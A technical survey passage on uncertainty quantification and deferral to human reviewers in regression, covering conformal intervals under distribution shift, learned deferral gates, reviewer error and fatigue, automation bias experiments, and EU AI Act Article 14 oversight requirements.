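Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, published in October 2026, ran a broader test on tables of engineering data. They compared 12 methods on seven datasets, all with 95% intervals, at three levels of difficulty:

- With no shift, they split the cases at random.
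- With a mild shift, the new cases came mostly from one end of a range, such as hot days, but the training data covered the whole range.
- With a hard shift, they trained on one regime and tested on another.

In five of the datasets, the hard shift required models to predict beyond the range of their training data. For example, they were trained on the strength of concrete up to 28 days old and tested on older concrete. In the sixth dataset, the shift was a new type of fault in aircraft engines, and in the seventh it was the air-quality sensors' first winter. Lawal and colleagues tuned every model on training data alone, as an engineer would have to.

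The table shows six of the methods. The last column gives the average interval width as a share of the target's range. A Gaussian process is a model that bases its estimates on similar training cases and usually predicts a wider spread the farther a new case is from them.

| Method | Interval coverage, no shift | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
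| NGBoost | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 15% |
| Conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformal quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 31% |
| Ensemble of Gaussian networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 56% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |

Eleven of the 12 methods always give an interval, and under the hard shift their average interval coverage ranged from 40% to 75%. Lawal and colleagues found no reliable difference in the overall quality of the intervals, but seven datasets are too few to detect a moderate difference.

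A model built from decision trees repeats the last value it learned when an input falls outside the training range. In a dataset of simulated buildings, the models trained on designs whose window area was at most 25% of the floor area, then predicted heating needs for designs at 40%. The true average at 40% was 25.4 kWh per square metre, but two tree-based models predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25%. The tree-based models' prediction intervals contained at most 4% of the true values. Conformal adjustment couldn't correct these intervals because it widens them by an amount learned from data on which the model was accurate.

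Gaussian processes did better mainly by predicting very wide intervals. On data from a ship's gas turbine, one version covered every true value with intervals twice as wide as the target's range. A system that defers cases with wide intervals would send all of these to a person, which is reasonable. But how quickly the intervals widen depends on a setting that the training data can't determine. Choosing this setting on held-out training cases lowered interval coverage from 100% to 80% on the ship data and raised it from 8% to 48% on the building data.

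The ensemble's intervals were much too narrow, but they still tended to be wider where the errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across the datasets. Ranking cases by interval width is therefore still useful for choosing a fixed number to inspect, but not for setting a threshold based on the cost of a review.

*SteelAgent* (2026) is a system for predicting the properties of steel. On a data source left out of training, its 90% intervals for tensile strength contained only about 38% of the true values, a shortfall of 52.4 percentage points. If the errors were Gaussian and centred on the estimates, their standard deviation was more than three times what the intervals implied.

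### A method that declines to answer

The twelfth method in the benchmark, weighted conformal prediction, can fail to produce an interval. It weights each past case by an estimate of how much more common such inputs are among the new cases than among the old. It then sets the interval's width from the weighted errors, treating the error on the new case as possibly infinite.

Suppose a dealer has 99 held-out cars with a weight of 1 each and wants a 95% interval. A new car with a weight of 5 makes up 5/104 of the total, or 4.8%, so the past errors still carry the required 95% of the weight. A new car with a weight of 10 makes up 9.2%, which leaves the past errors with less than 95%. The interval then becomes infinite, and the dealer has to defer the car.

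Under the hard shift, the method declined 85% of cases on average, and 98% on the five datasets that went beyond the training range. Declining is the right response because past errors carry no information about those cases, but the method still isn't completely safe. On the concrete dataset, it answered only 3% of cases, about eight per run, and 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

The method also declines many cases it could in principle handle. Under the mild shift, it refused 76% of cases on a small dataset about yachts. This happens because unequal weights leave only a few past cases with much influence. Inaccurate weights were not the cause, since using exact weights on the datasets where Lawal and colleagues could calculate them raised the share of refusals slightly, from 26% to 28%.

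Weighting also assumes that the relation between inputs and target stays the same. In the air-quality data, winter and the ageing of the sensors changed that relation. On any single input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings lay outside the earlier range, so a range check would have flagged almost nothing. In one run, interval coverage for the Gaussian process was between 69% and 74% in every month from December to March. Coverage on held-out hours from before December had been between 93% and 97% for each of the four methods in that run, so a test in November would not have revealed the problem.

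Lawal and colleagues point out that only new outcomes can reveal such a change. They found that interval coverage fell most where point estimates got much worse (a rank correlation of 0.74). A dealer could therefore compare the errors on the first few sales of each month with those on earlier held-out cars, though slow sales would delay the check.

Splitting the data carelessly can also cause a problem, even without any shift. The aircraft-engine data contain many measurements of each engine. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated on measurements from engines that the model had already trained on, interval coverage on new engines was 2 to 6 percentage points lower than when they set whole engines aside. A used-car dealer could make the same mistake if listings of the same car appeared in both the training and calibration data.

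### Narrow intervals that miss

Predicted spreads can mislead even when the new cases resemble the old ones. Rubi and Katz tested this in November 2026 by measuring how well the width of 95% intervals predicts two kinds of failure on 18 tabular datasets. The first is an interval miss, where the true value lies outside the interval. The second is a large point error, which they define as a case where the true value lies inside the interval but the estimate is off by more than the median error for such cases.

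They measured this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case that failed has a higher score than a randomly chosen case that didn't, with ties counting as half. A perfect score gives an AUROC of 1, and a random score gives 0.5.

The median AUROC of interval width was 0.72 for detecting large point errors but only 0.38 for detecting intervals that missed the true value. Wider intervals were therefore less likely to miss it, and deferring them removed many cases in which the interval contained the true value.

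The result for point errors follows partly from where the model places its estimate. In these tests the estimate is always inside the interval, so if the true value is inside too, the error can't exceed the interval's width. The error has no such limit when the true value is outside the interval.

The AUROC for misses can fall below 0.5. Suppose every hatchback on a lot has a true standard deviation of 1,000 euros, but the model arbitrarily predicts 700 for half of them and 1,300 for the other half. A conformal adjustment to 90% coverage multiplies both numbers by about 1.89.

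| Predicted standard deviation | Adjusted interval | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | ± 1,323 euros | 81% |
| 1,300 | ± 2,457 euros | 99% |
| All cars | | 90% |

The intervals that are too narrow are the ones that miss the true value, so using interval width to predict misses gives an AUROC of 0.26. A dealer who automates the estimates for cars with narrow intervals is choosing the cars whose uncertainty the model has underestimated.

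### Learning when the interval will miss

Rubi and Katz's own method, SelPI, trains a network to predict these failures directly. Besides the interval and the estimate, the network outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, called gates. One gate is trained to be low where the interval is likely to miss the true value, and the other where the squared error is likely to be large. The system automates a case only if both gates are above their thresholds.

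If each gate accepts 85% of cases, the two together accept at least 70%, because they reject at most 30% between them. Training penalizes the gates if they jointly accept less than this minimum. An extra set of outputs trains on every case, so the network keeps learning from the cases it would defer.

To compare rankings fairly, Rubi and Katz used the same predictions and changed only the deferral rule. They judged the automated cases by an interval score, which for a 95% interval is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. For a hatchback with an interval from 18,040 to 21,960 euros, the score is 3,920 if the price falls inside. If the car is electric and sells for 17,000, the score is 3,920 + 40 × 1,040, or 45,520. An interval for a convertible that is four times as wide but contains the price scores only 15,680.

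By this score, a learned gate beat ranking by width on all 18 datasets. It closed a median of 87% of the gap between ranking by width and an ideal ranking made in hindsight. With about 70% of cases automated, the intervals it accepted were a median of 9% wider, but 5.4% of them missed the true value, compared with 11.3% when cases were ranked by width. The gate also beat ranking by the disagreement among five separately trained networks, which usually did worse than ranking by width.

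SelPI does less well when the only goal is an accurate point estimate. Rubi and Katz compared it with SelectiveNet, which predicts no interval, at an automation rate of 70%. SelPI had the lower error on 14 datasets and tied on two. It had the higher error on the robot-arm and ship datasets, where the targets are almost fully predictable. Some of SelPI's wins may come from its better underlying network rather than its gates.

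SelPI lost more clearly to SelectiveNet on a dataset of about 172,000 photographs of faces. With between 70% and 80% of cases automated, SelectiveNet's estimates of age were off by 6.3 years on average, while SelPI's were off by 8.2 in its median run. A plain interval model that answered every case was off by 7.7 years, so SelPI's deferrals didn't make up for the accuracy it lost in training. Rubi and Katz found that the gates help most when the size of the errors varies a lot from case to case, which it didn't here.

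The gates also learn from past cases. They can recognize kinds of car for which the intervals have often failed to contain the true value, but they have no examples of a kind that has never been sold. Rubi and Katz did a rough check on the 20% of cases at the extreme of one input, chosen because errors were large there. In that group, the gate's deferral rate rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 5 points for ranking by width. But the training data included similar cases, so this test is much easier than a real shift.

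### Why the variance rule still holds

Deferring the cases with the highest conditional variance is optimal under squared error, a result that Rubi and Katz cite. Their findings don't contradict it, because the proof assumes that the dealer knows the true mean and variance of each car's price. SelPI's widths are only estimates of the spread, and counting prices that fall outside their intervals is a different loss from squared error.

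If a model knew the true distributions, each of its 95% intervals would have exactly a 5% chance of missing, so no score could predict the misses and interval width would have an AUROC of 0.5. If the distributions were also Gaussian, the expected interval score would be about 4.68 times the standard deviation, so ranking by width would be optimal for that score. The observed AUROC of 0.38 is therefore a sign of errors in the estimated widths.

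Multiplying all the widths by the same number wouldn't fix these errors. Rabanser (2025) similarly argues in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that better calibration alone can't correct a classifier's bad ranking.

Deferring cases with the learned gate also gave lower squared error than deferring them by width on all 18 tabular datasets and two image datasets. This fits the more general rule of ranking cases by the expected loss of the model in use, because a gate trained on that model's errors can pick up some of its bias as well as the scatter in prices.

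### How deferral breaks the conformal guarantee

If cases are exchangeable, a conformal interval contains the true value with at least the stated probability, averaged over possible past and new cases. Jin and Ren (2024) note in *Confidence on the Focal* that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee that probability for every possible input with intervals of finite length.

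Deferral breaks this guarantee even without any shift. In the example with the mistaken standard deviations, 90% of all the intervals are correct. If the dealer defers the half with wide intervals, only 81% of the remaining intervals are correct. The new cars are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, because the dealer has selected only among the new cars.

The effect can be much larger. Jin and Ren cite an analysis of drug data in which the prediction sets, the equivalent of intervals for yes-or-no outcomes, were supposed to be wrong only 1% of the time. Among the compounds that the method confidently labelled as active, more than 30% of the sets were wrong. Selection can also leave intervals that are too wide. If a conformal method gives hatchbacks and convertibles 90% intervals of the same width and the dealer defers the convertibles, nearly 100% of the remaining intervals are correct,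 but they are three times as wide as they need to be.

Jin and Ren correct this by calibrating on past cases that the system would also have selected. For each new car that the dealer automates, their method finds each held-out car that the dealer would have automated in the new car's place, and sets the interval from the errors on those cars alone. In the example, these are the cars with a predicted standard deviation of 700 euros. Their errors would widen the interval from 1,323 to about 1,645 euros on either side and return coverage among the automated cars to 90%.

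The drawback is a smaller calibration sample, since automating half the cars leaves only about half the held-out cars for calibration. The rule for choosing cars also must not depend on the order of the held-out cars. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) relies on a similar condition for classification. It proves that the selected cases stay exchangeable if the selection rule treats all cases symmetrically.

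Many businesses would break that condition. A dealer whose inspectors are fully booked by Thursday may use the automated estimate on Friday for a car that would have gone to review on Monday. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) studies cases that arrive one at a time, where earlier events affect the decision whether to review. It shows that such rules violate the symmetry the earlier methods depend on, and it develops a replacement based on permutation tests.

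### Guaranteeing the size of the error

Correct interval coverage among the automated cars still doesn't limit how much money the dealer loses. The method in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) guarantees a limit on the error itself, and it works with any model and any uncertainty score, as long as the loss has a maximum.

Suppose the dealer counts every error above 5,000 euros as 5,000 and has 999 held-out cars. It wants the errors on automated cars to add up to no more than 300 euros, on average, for each car that arrives, with deferred cars counting as zero. In its simplest form, Bai and Jin's method then works as follows:

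1. Find the held-out cars whose uncertainty score is no higher than the new car's.
2. Add up their errors, and add 5,000 euros for the new car, the worst that could happen.
3. Divide the total by 1,000, the number of cars including the new one.
4. Automate the new car if the result is at most 300 euros.

For 100 new cars, the expected total error is then at most 30,000 euros. This limit holds even with a poor uncertainty score, but the dealer will defer more cars than necessary.

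A limit on the total error still lets the dealer automate ten cars with an average error of 3,000 euros. Bai and Jin therefore offer another version that limits the average error per automated case. They tested both versions on predictions of how long patients stay in intensive care, with a sample of 10,000 patients, and the squared errors on the automated cases stayed close to the chosen limits.

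Both limits hold on average over many possible samples, so results in a particular month can exceed them. They also assume that the cases are exchangeable. Bai and Jin extend the method to shifts in the inputs by using the same kind of weights as weighted conformal prediction. The extended method stayed within its limits on drug data with an artificial shift towards certain molecular weights, even though it had to estimate the statistical weights.

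When the weights are estimated, the guarantee holds only approximately, and only if the sample is large and the weights are accurate. It also requires the relation between inputs and target to stay the same. If a new tax lowers the price of every hatchback, the weights don't change, and the method keeps automating estimates for the same cars, with errors far above the limit.

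## What human review adds and what it costs

The deferral rules so far have charged a fixed cost for every review, which had to include any errors the reviewer makes. But reviewers are better at some cases than others, so it helps to separate the fee b from the error in the reviewer's own estimate, M. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, state the resulting rule for squared error, which is to consult an expert when the expected reduction in error exceeds the fee. The dealer should therefore defer a car with inputs x when

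E[(Y − f(x))² | x] > E[(Y − M)² | x] + b.

The next table applies this to four cars, with a fee of 1. All figures are in millions of squared euros.

| Car | Model's expected error | Reviewer's expected error | Saving from review, after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common hatchback | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Electric hatchback that the model overprices | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Convertible that may have been restored | 16 | 4 | 11 |
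| Convertible whose price depends on who comes to the auction | 16 | 16 | −1 |

The model predicts the same variance for the two convertibles, and a variance threshold of 4 million would send both to review. But an expert can't learn which collectors will bid by inspecting the second car, so the inspection adds the fee without improving the estimate.

The reviewer's expected error has three parts:

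E[(Y − M)² | x] = σ²(x) + E[(M − f*(x))² | x] − 2 Cov(Y, M | x).

The covariance is positive only if the reviewer's estimate reflects something about the price that the inputs leave out. Suppose restoration accounts for 12 million of the first convertible's 16 million variance, and the expert prices it correctly. The second term and the covariance are then both 12 million, and the error is 16 + 12 − 24 = 4 million. A reviewer who knows only the inputs can still correct a biased model, as with the electric hatchback, but can't get the error below σ²(x).

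A dealer with a fixed number of inspections should rank cars by how much an expert would reduce the model's error. If an expert could reduce the error on another convertible only from 16 to 12 million, the dealer should inspect the electric hatchback first, even though the model's error on it is smaller.

### Predicting who will be wrong

Research that accounts for the reviewer's errors is called learning to defer, and most of it deals with classification. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to decide whether a patient with diabetes needs a specialist. Several doctors had graded each test photograph separately. A group had then discussed it and agreed on a grade, which served as the right answer.

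Raghu and colleagues trained one network to make the diagnosis and two smaller ones to predict errors, one predicting where doctors would disagree and the other where the diagnostic network would be wrong. They ranked the photographs by the difference between the two predictions and gave the diagnostic network those on which it had the greatest predicted advantage.

The doctors' error rate was about 5.5% and the network's was 4%. The best division of the work between them lowered the error rate to 3.5%. Although the network was better on average, doctors were less likely to be wrong on about 5% of the photographs. The network made no errors on the 44% of photographs at the other end of the ranking. Ranking by the network's own uncertainty produced a smaller error-free group, 35% of the total, and improved the overall result by less.

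Some of the gain came from having more doctors grade each remaining photograph. The comparison keeps the total number of grades fixed, so automating half the photographs doubles the number of grades for each of the others. The doctors' grades came from existing records, so the result can't show how doctors would perform if they saw only the cases that software sent them.

### When more review makes the result worse

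De, Okati and colleagues (2019), in *Regression Under Human Assistance*, applied the idea to numerical scores. Their model is ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. If people take the set S of training cases and the model takes the rest, the total loss is

Σ_{i in S} cᵢ + Σ_{i not in S} [(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²],

where cᵢ is the human error on case i, w holds the model's coefficients and λ sets the penalty. Choosing S and w together is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. De and colleagues use a greedy method that hands over one case at a time, always the one that reduces the total loss most, and refits the model. A separate classifier then decides whether a new case resembles those handed over.

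The greedy method trains the model only on the cases it will handle. Li and colleagues warned against this for flexible models, but it can help with simple ones such as a straight line. The greedy method had a lower error at most automation rates than a version of Raghu and colleagues' approach, which first fits the model to every case.

In one test, De and colleagues made simulated reviewers almost perfect on some eye images and poor on the rest. As the reviewers took more images, the error fell until they ran out of images they were good at, and then rose. For example, suppose the model's squared error is 0.1 on every image, while the reviewers' is zero on 40% of images and 0.25 on the others. The average error is 0.06 with 40% of images deferred, 0.09 with 60% and 0.15 with all of them. Similarly, a dealer who keeps adding inspectors could spend more and get less accurate prices.

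Computers generated the reviewers' answers for all three sets of eye images. Only the fourth dataset, about 25,000 tweets scored for hate speech, used real people's scores. The right answer for each tweet was the average of those same people's scores, which gave them an advantage over the model.

### Choosing an expert and correcting the answer

If several experts are available, the dealer can compare the expected squared error plus fee for each. Suppose a generalist has a fee of 0.5 million squared euros and an expected squared error of 7 million on a convertible, while a specialist has a fee of 3 million and an expected squared error of 2 million. The specialist has the lower total, at 5 million against 7.5 million. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) develops training methods for this problem, with fees that can differ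 from case to case. The earlier method by Cheng and colleagues is the special case with one expert under squared error.

*Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* (2024) tested deferral methods with one, two and three experts on data about aerofoils, housing and concrete. These datasets contain no human estimates, so the experiments can test the training method but can't show how much real reviewers would add.

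An inaccurate expert can still be worth paying if the errors are predictable. Suppose an appraiser overestimates by 2,000 euros on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000 euros. The expected squared error is 5 million, but subtracting 2,000 euros from every estimate reduces it to 1 million. If the model's expected squared error is 4 million and the appraiser's fee is equivalent to 1 million on the same scale, the appraiser is worth consulting only if the dealer makes this correction.

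Montreuil and colleagues' method learns such corrections from past answers. It fixes a formula before requesting the expert's answer, then adjusts that answer based on how far it is from the model's estimate. Early corrections are poor, which makes the expert look less useful than they are. If the system then stopped consulting that expert, it would never learn a better correction, so the method favours experts whose value is still uncertain.

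The method tested by Montreuil and colleagues, which corrects experts' answers, had a lower cost, including fees, than seven methods that used the answers unchanged, on all four datasets. On weather data from Jena in Germany, its cost was 3.73, compared with 4.02 for the best alternative. When the fee was raised to 50 times its original level, the share of cases sent to an expert fell from 96% to 0.1%, and the advantage almost disappeared. The experts were other models and simulated sensors, so the tests didn't show how people react to being corrected. A human appraiser who learns that the software subtracts 2,000 euros from their estimates might start adding 2,000 euros to compensate.

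### Tired reviewers

The rule also assumes that deferring one car doesn't affect the cost of deferring the next, which is untrue if reviewers get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues' system accounts for how far into a session the reviewer is and whether the reviewer's recent answers were right. They tested it on image labelling, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real people. It was right more often than a system that ignored time, by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points for the three simulated reviewers. When they replayed 200 real answers from each person, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small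 to distinguish from chance.

Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of reviewer fatigue. Without feedback on whether the reviewer's answers were right, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. A dealer might therefore gain something just by sending inspectors fewer difficult cars at the end of a shift. Feedback matters more when a reviewer has an unusually bad day, but a system that stops deferring to a tired reviewer gets no new answers, so it can't detect when the reviewer has recovered.

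*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) treats deferral as a planning problem. Its system tracks how many cases the reviewer has handled and must keep the total workload between a lower and an upper limit. Each deferral incurs the fee and may also make the reviewer less accurate on later cases.

### What reaches the review queue

Deferral changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, measured this on 10,705 answers from a small language model, mostly to questions about a given passage. They trained a simple scorer to predict from the model's internal state whether each answer was right. With the threshold set so that 95% of the automated answers were right, the system automated 62% of all answers. Of the answers left for review, 43% were wrong, compared with 19%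 overall.

A reviewer would therefore find one wrong answer in every 2.3 reviewed, compared with one in 5.3 if the answers were chosen at random. With the next-best scorer, 24% of the queue was wrong, or one answer in 4.2. Better ranking saves reviewers' time, but the study had no human reviewers, so it did not test whether they would catch the mistakes.

Deferred cases can also take longer to review. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied the task of checking photographs from automatic wildlife cameras for animals. Deferring 1% of the images would leave people about 1,000 a month to check instead of 109,000, which they estimate would cut the work from 302 hours to 3. They allow 10 seconds for every image in this estimate, but also say that easy images take only one second. On those figures, checking everything would take about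 33 hours, and the hardest 1% of images would account for about 9% of that time. A dealer who sets the fee from the average length of an inspection could make the same mistake of assuming that all cases take equally long.

The reviewers' usual accuracy can be just as misleading. Individual volunteers had labelled about 96% of the wildlife images correctly, but in Bondi and colleagues' experiment, unaided participants were right on only 58% of the deferred ones. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the participants weren't the original volunteers and the researchers had selected images so that the model was right on exactly half. But people also did worse on the images the model had got wrong. When they couldn't see its prediction, they were right on 51% of those images, compared with 66% of the ones it had classified correctly. The reviewer's expected error therefore needs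 to be measured on deferred cases.

When a language model decides which cases to escalate to a person, the number of cases people must review is hard to predict. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) told models how accurate their predictions were likely to be and let them choose whether to escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its decisions when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. The analysis counts the human decision as correct by definition, so it leaves out reviewer error.

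### Should reviewers see the model's estimate?

People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to stay close to it, which is called anchoring. Suppose the model prices the electric hatchback at 20,000 euros and an inspector would have said 17,000, the correct average. If the inspector moves halfway towards the model's price, the estimate is 1,500 euros too high. This adds 2.25 million to the expected squared error, which reduces the saving from the review from 8 million to 5.75 million.

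Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online to test what reviewers should be told. Each person judged 80 deferred images, 20 under each of four conditions. Accuracy was 58.4% when participants received no information about the model and 61.9% when they were told only that it had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that this message made people concentrate harder. Across all conditions, showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

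Compared with no information, showing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others. If those effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would help once the model was right on more than about 63% of the deferred cases. The model was right on 50% of the deferred cases in this experiment, by design, and on about 58% of the images it would defer in practice. The best policy may depend on how many cases a system defers, because deferring more cases usually raises the share of correct predictions among them.

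Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found that telling people about a deferral can also do harm. They asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. Each clinician first chose treatments for three patients without a model. For six more patients, half of the clinicians saw all of the model's predictions, while the other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones.

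The table compares decisions on the conditions for which the model was wrong or would have deferred.

| | No model | Predictions shown | Told that the model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the deferral message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed in advance that it didn't. The predictions still on the screen for other conditions may also have drawn their attention. Participants in Bondi and colleagues' study answered only one question per image, which may be why they didn't have this problem.

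Clinicians always reviewed the cases without a model first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference from the first column. They were randomly assigned to versions of the model, so the other two columns are easier to compare with each other. Among clinicians who had used such tools before, missed treatments rose by only 2 points under deferral, compared with 13 among the others. That suggests training could help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people.

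Both experiments used yes-or-no decisions, so the size of the effect on prices or bone ages is unknown. They are still good evidence against assuming that a reviewer's error, estimated from work done without the system, will be the same with it.

### What a distribution can tell a reviewer

A reviewer who receives just a flag learns only that the case needs attention. A predictive distribution can also indicate what kind of attention it needs, as the two peaks did for the car with possible hidden damage. For a mortgaged home, the lender can tell the appraiser the probability that the home is worth less than the loan.

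The distribution also lets the dealer combine the model's estimate with the expert's instead of throwing the first away. Suppose the model gives a convertible a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 20,000 euros and a standard deviation of 4,000. An expert then says 24,000, and the expert's errors have a standard deviation of 2,000. If those errors are independent of the price and the model's estimate, each number should have a weight proportional to one over its variance:

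(20,000/16 + 24,000/4) / (1/16 + 1/4) = 23,200 euros.

Moving the expert's answer a fifth of the way towards the model's gives an expected squared error of 3.2 million, compared with 4 million for the expert alone and 16 million for the model alone. Montreuil and colleagues learn corrections of this kind.

The calculation fails if the expert saw the model's estimate of 20,000 euros and moved towards it, because that estimate then counts twice. A sensible procedure is to tell the reviewer the reason for the deferral, such as possible damage, and collect an independent estimate before showing the distribution. Neither experiment tested this procedure. Bondi and colleagues also cite research showing that people can misread uncertainty estimates, so a short explanation might work better than a graph.

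Even with a distribution, the dealer can't tell whether a reviewer will do better than the model. The two convertibles at the start could have identical distributions even though an expert can help with only one of them. To find out which one, the dealer needs records of how well experts have done on similar cars.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The oversight measures should be proportionate to the risk and to how independently the system acts. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes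 assessing a person's creditworthiness but not pricing used cars. Software that estimates bone age may count as high-risk if it is a medical device.

The requirement was originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

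A deferral rule alone probably wouldn't satisfy Article 14. It gives people control only over cases with uncertain estimates. The overpriced electric hatchbacks have small standard deviations, so they never reach a reviewer. The article doesn't require a person to check every output, so a company can still automate cases, but someone must be able to monitor how they turn out, reverse individual decisions and shut the system down. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people also review some high-confidence estimates, which would help with the monitoring.

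The requirement on automation bias also makes the wording of a deferral message important. If clinicians take "the model defers to you" as a sign that a patient is healthy, the hospital doesn't get their independent judgment, even though they review the case.
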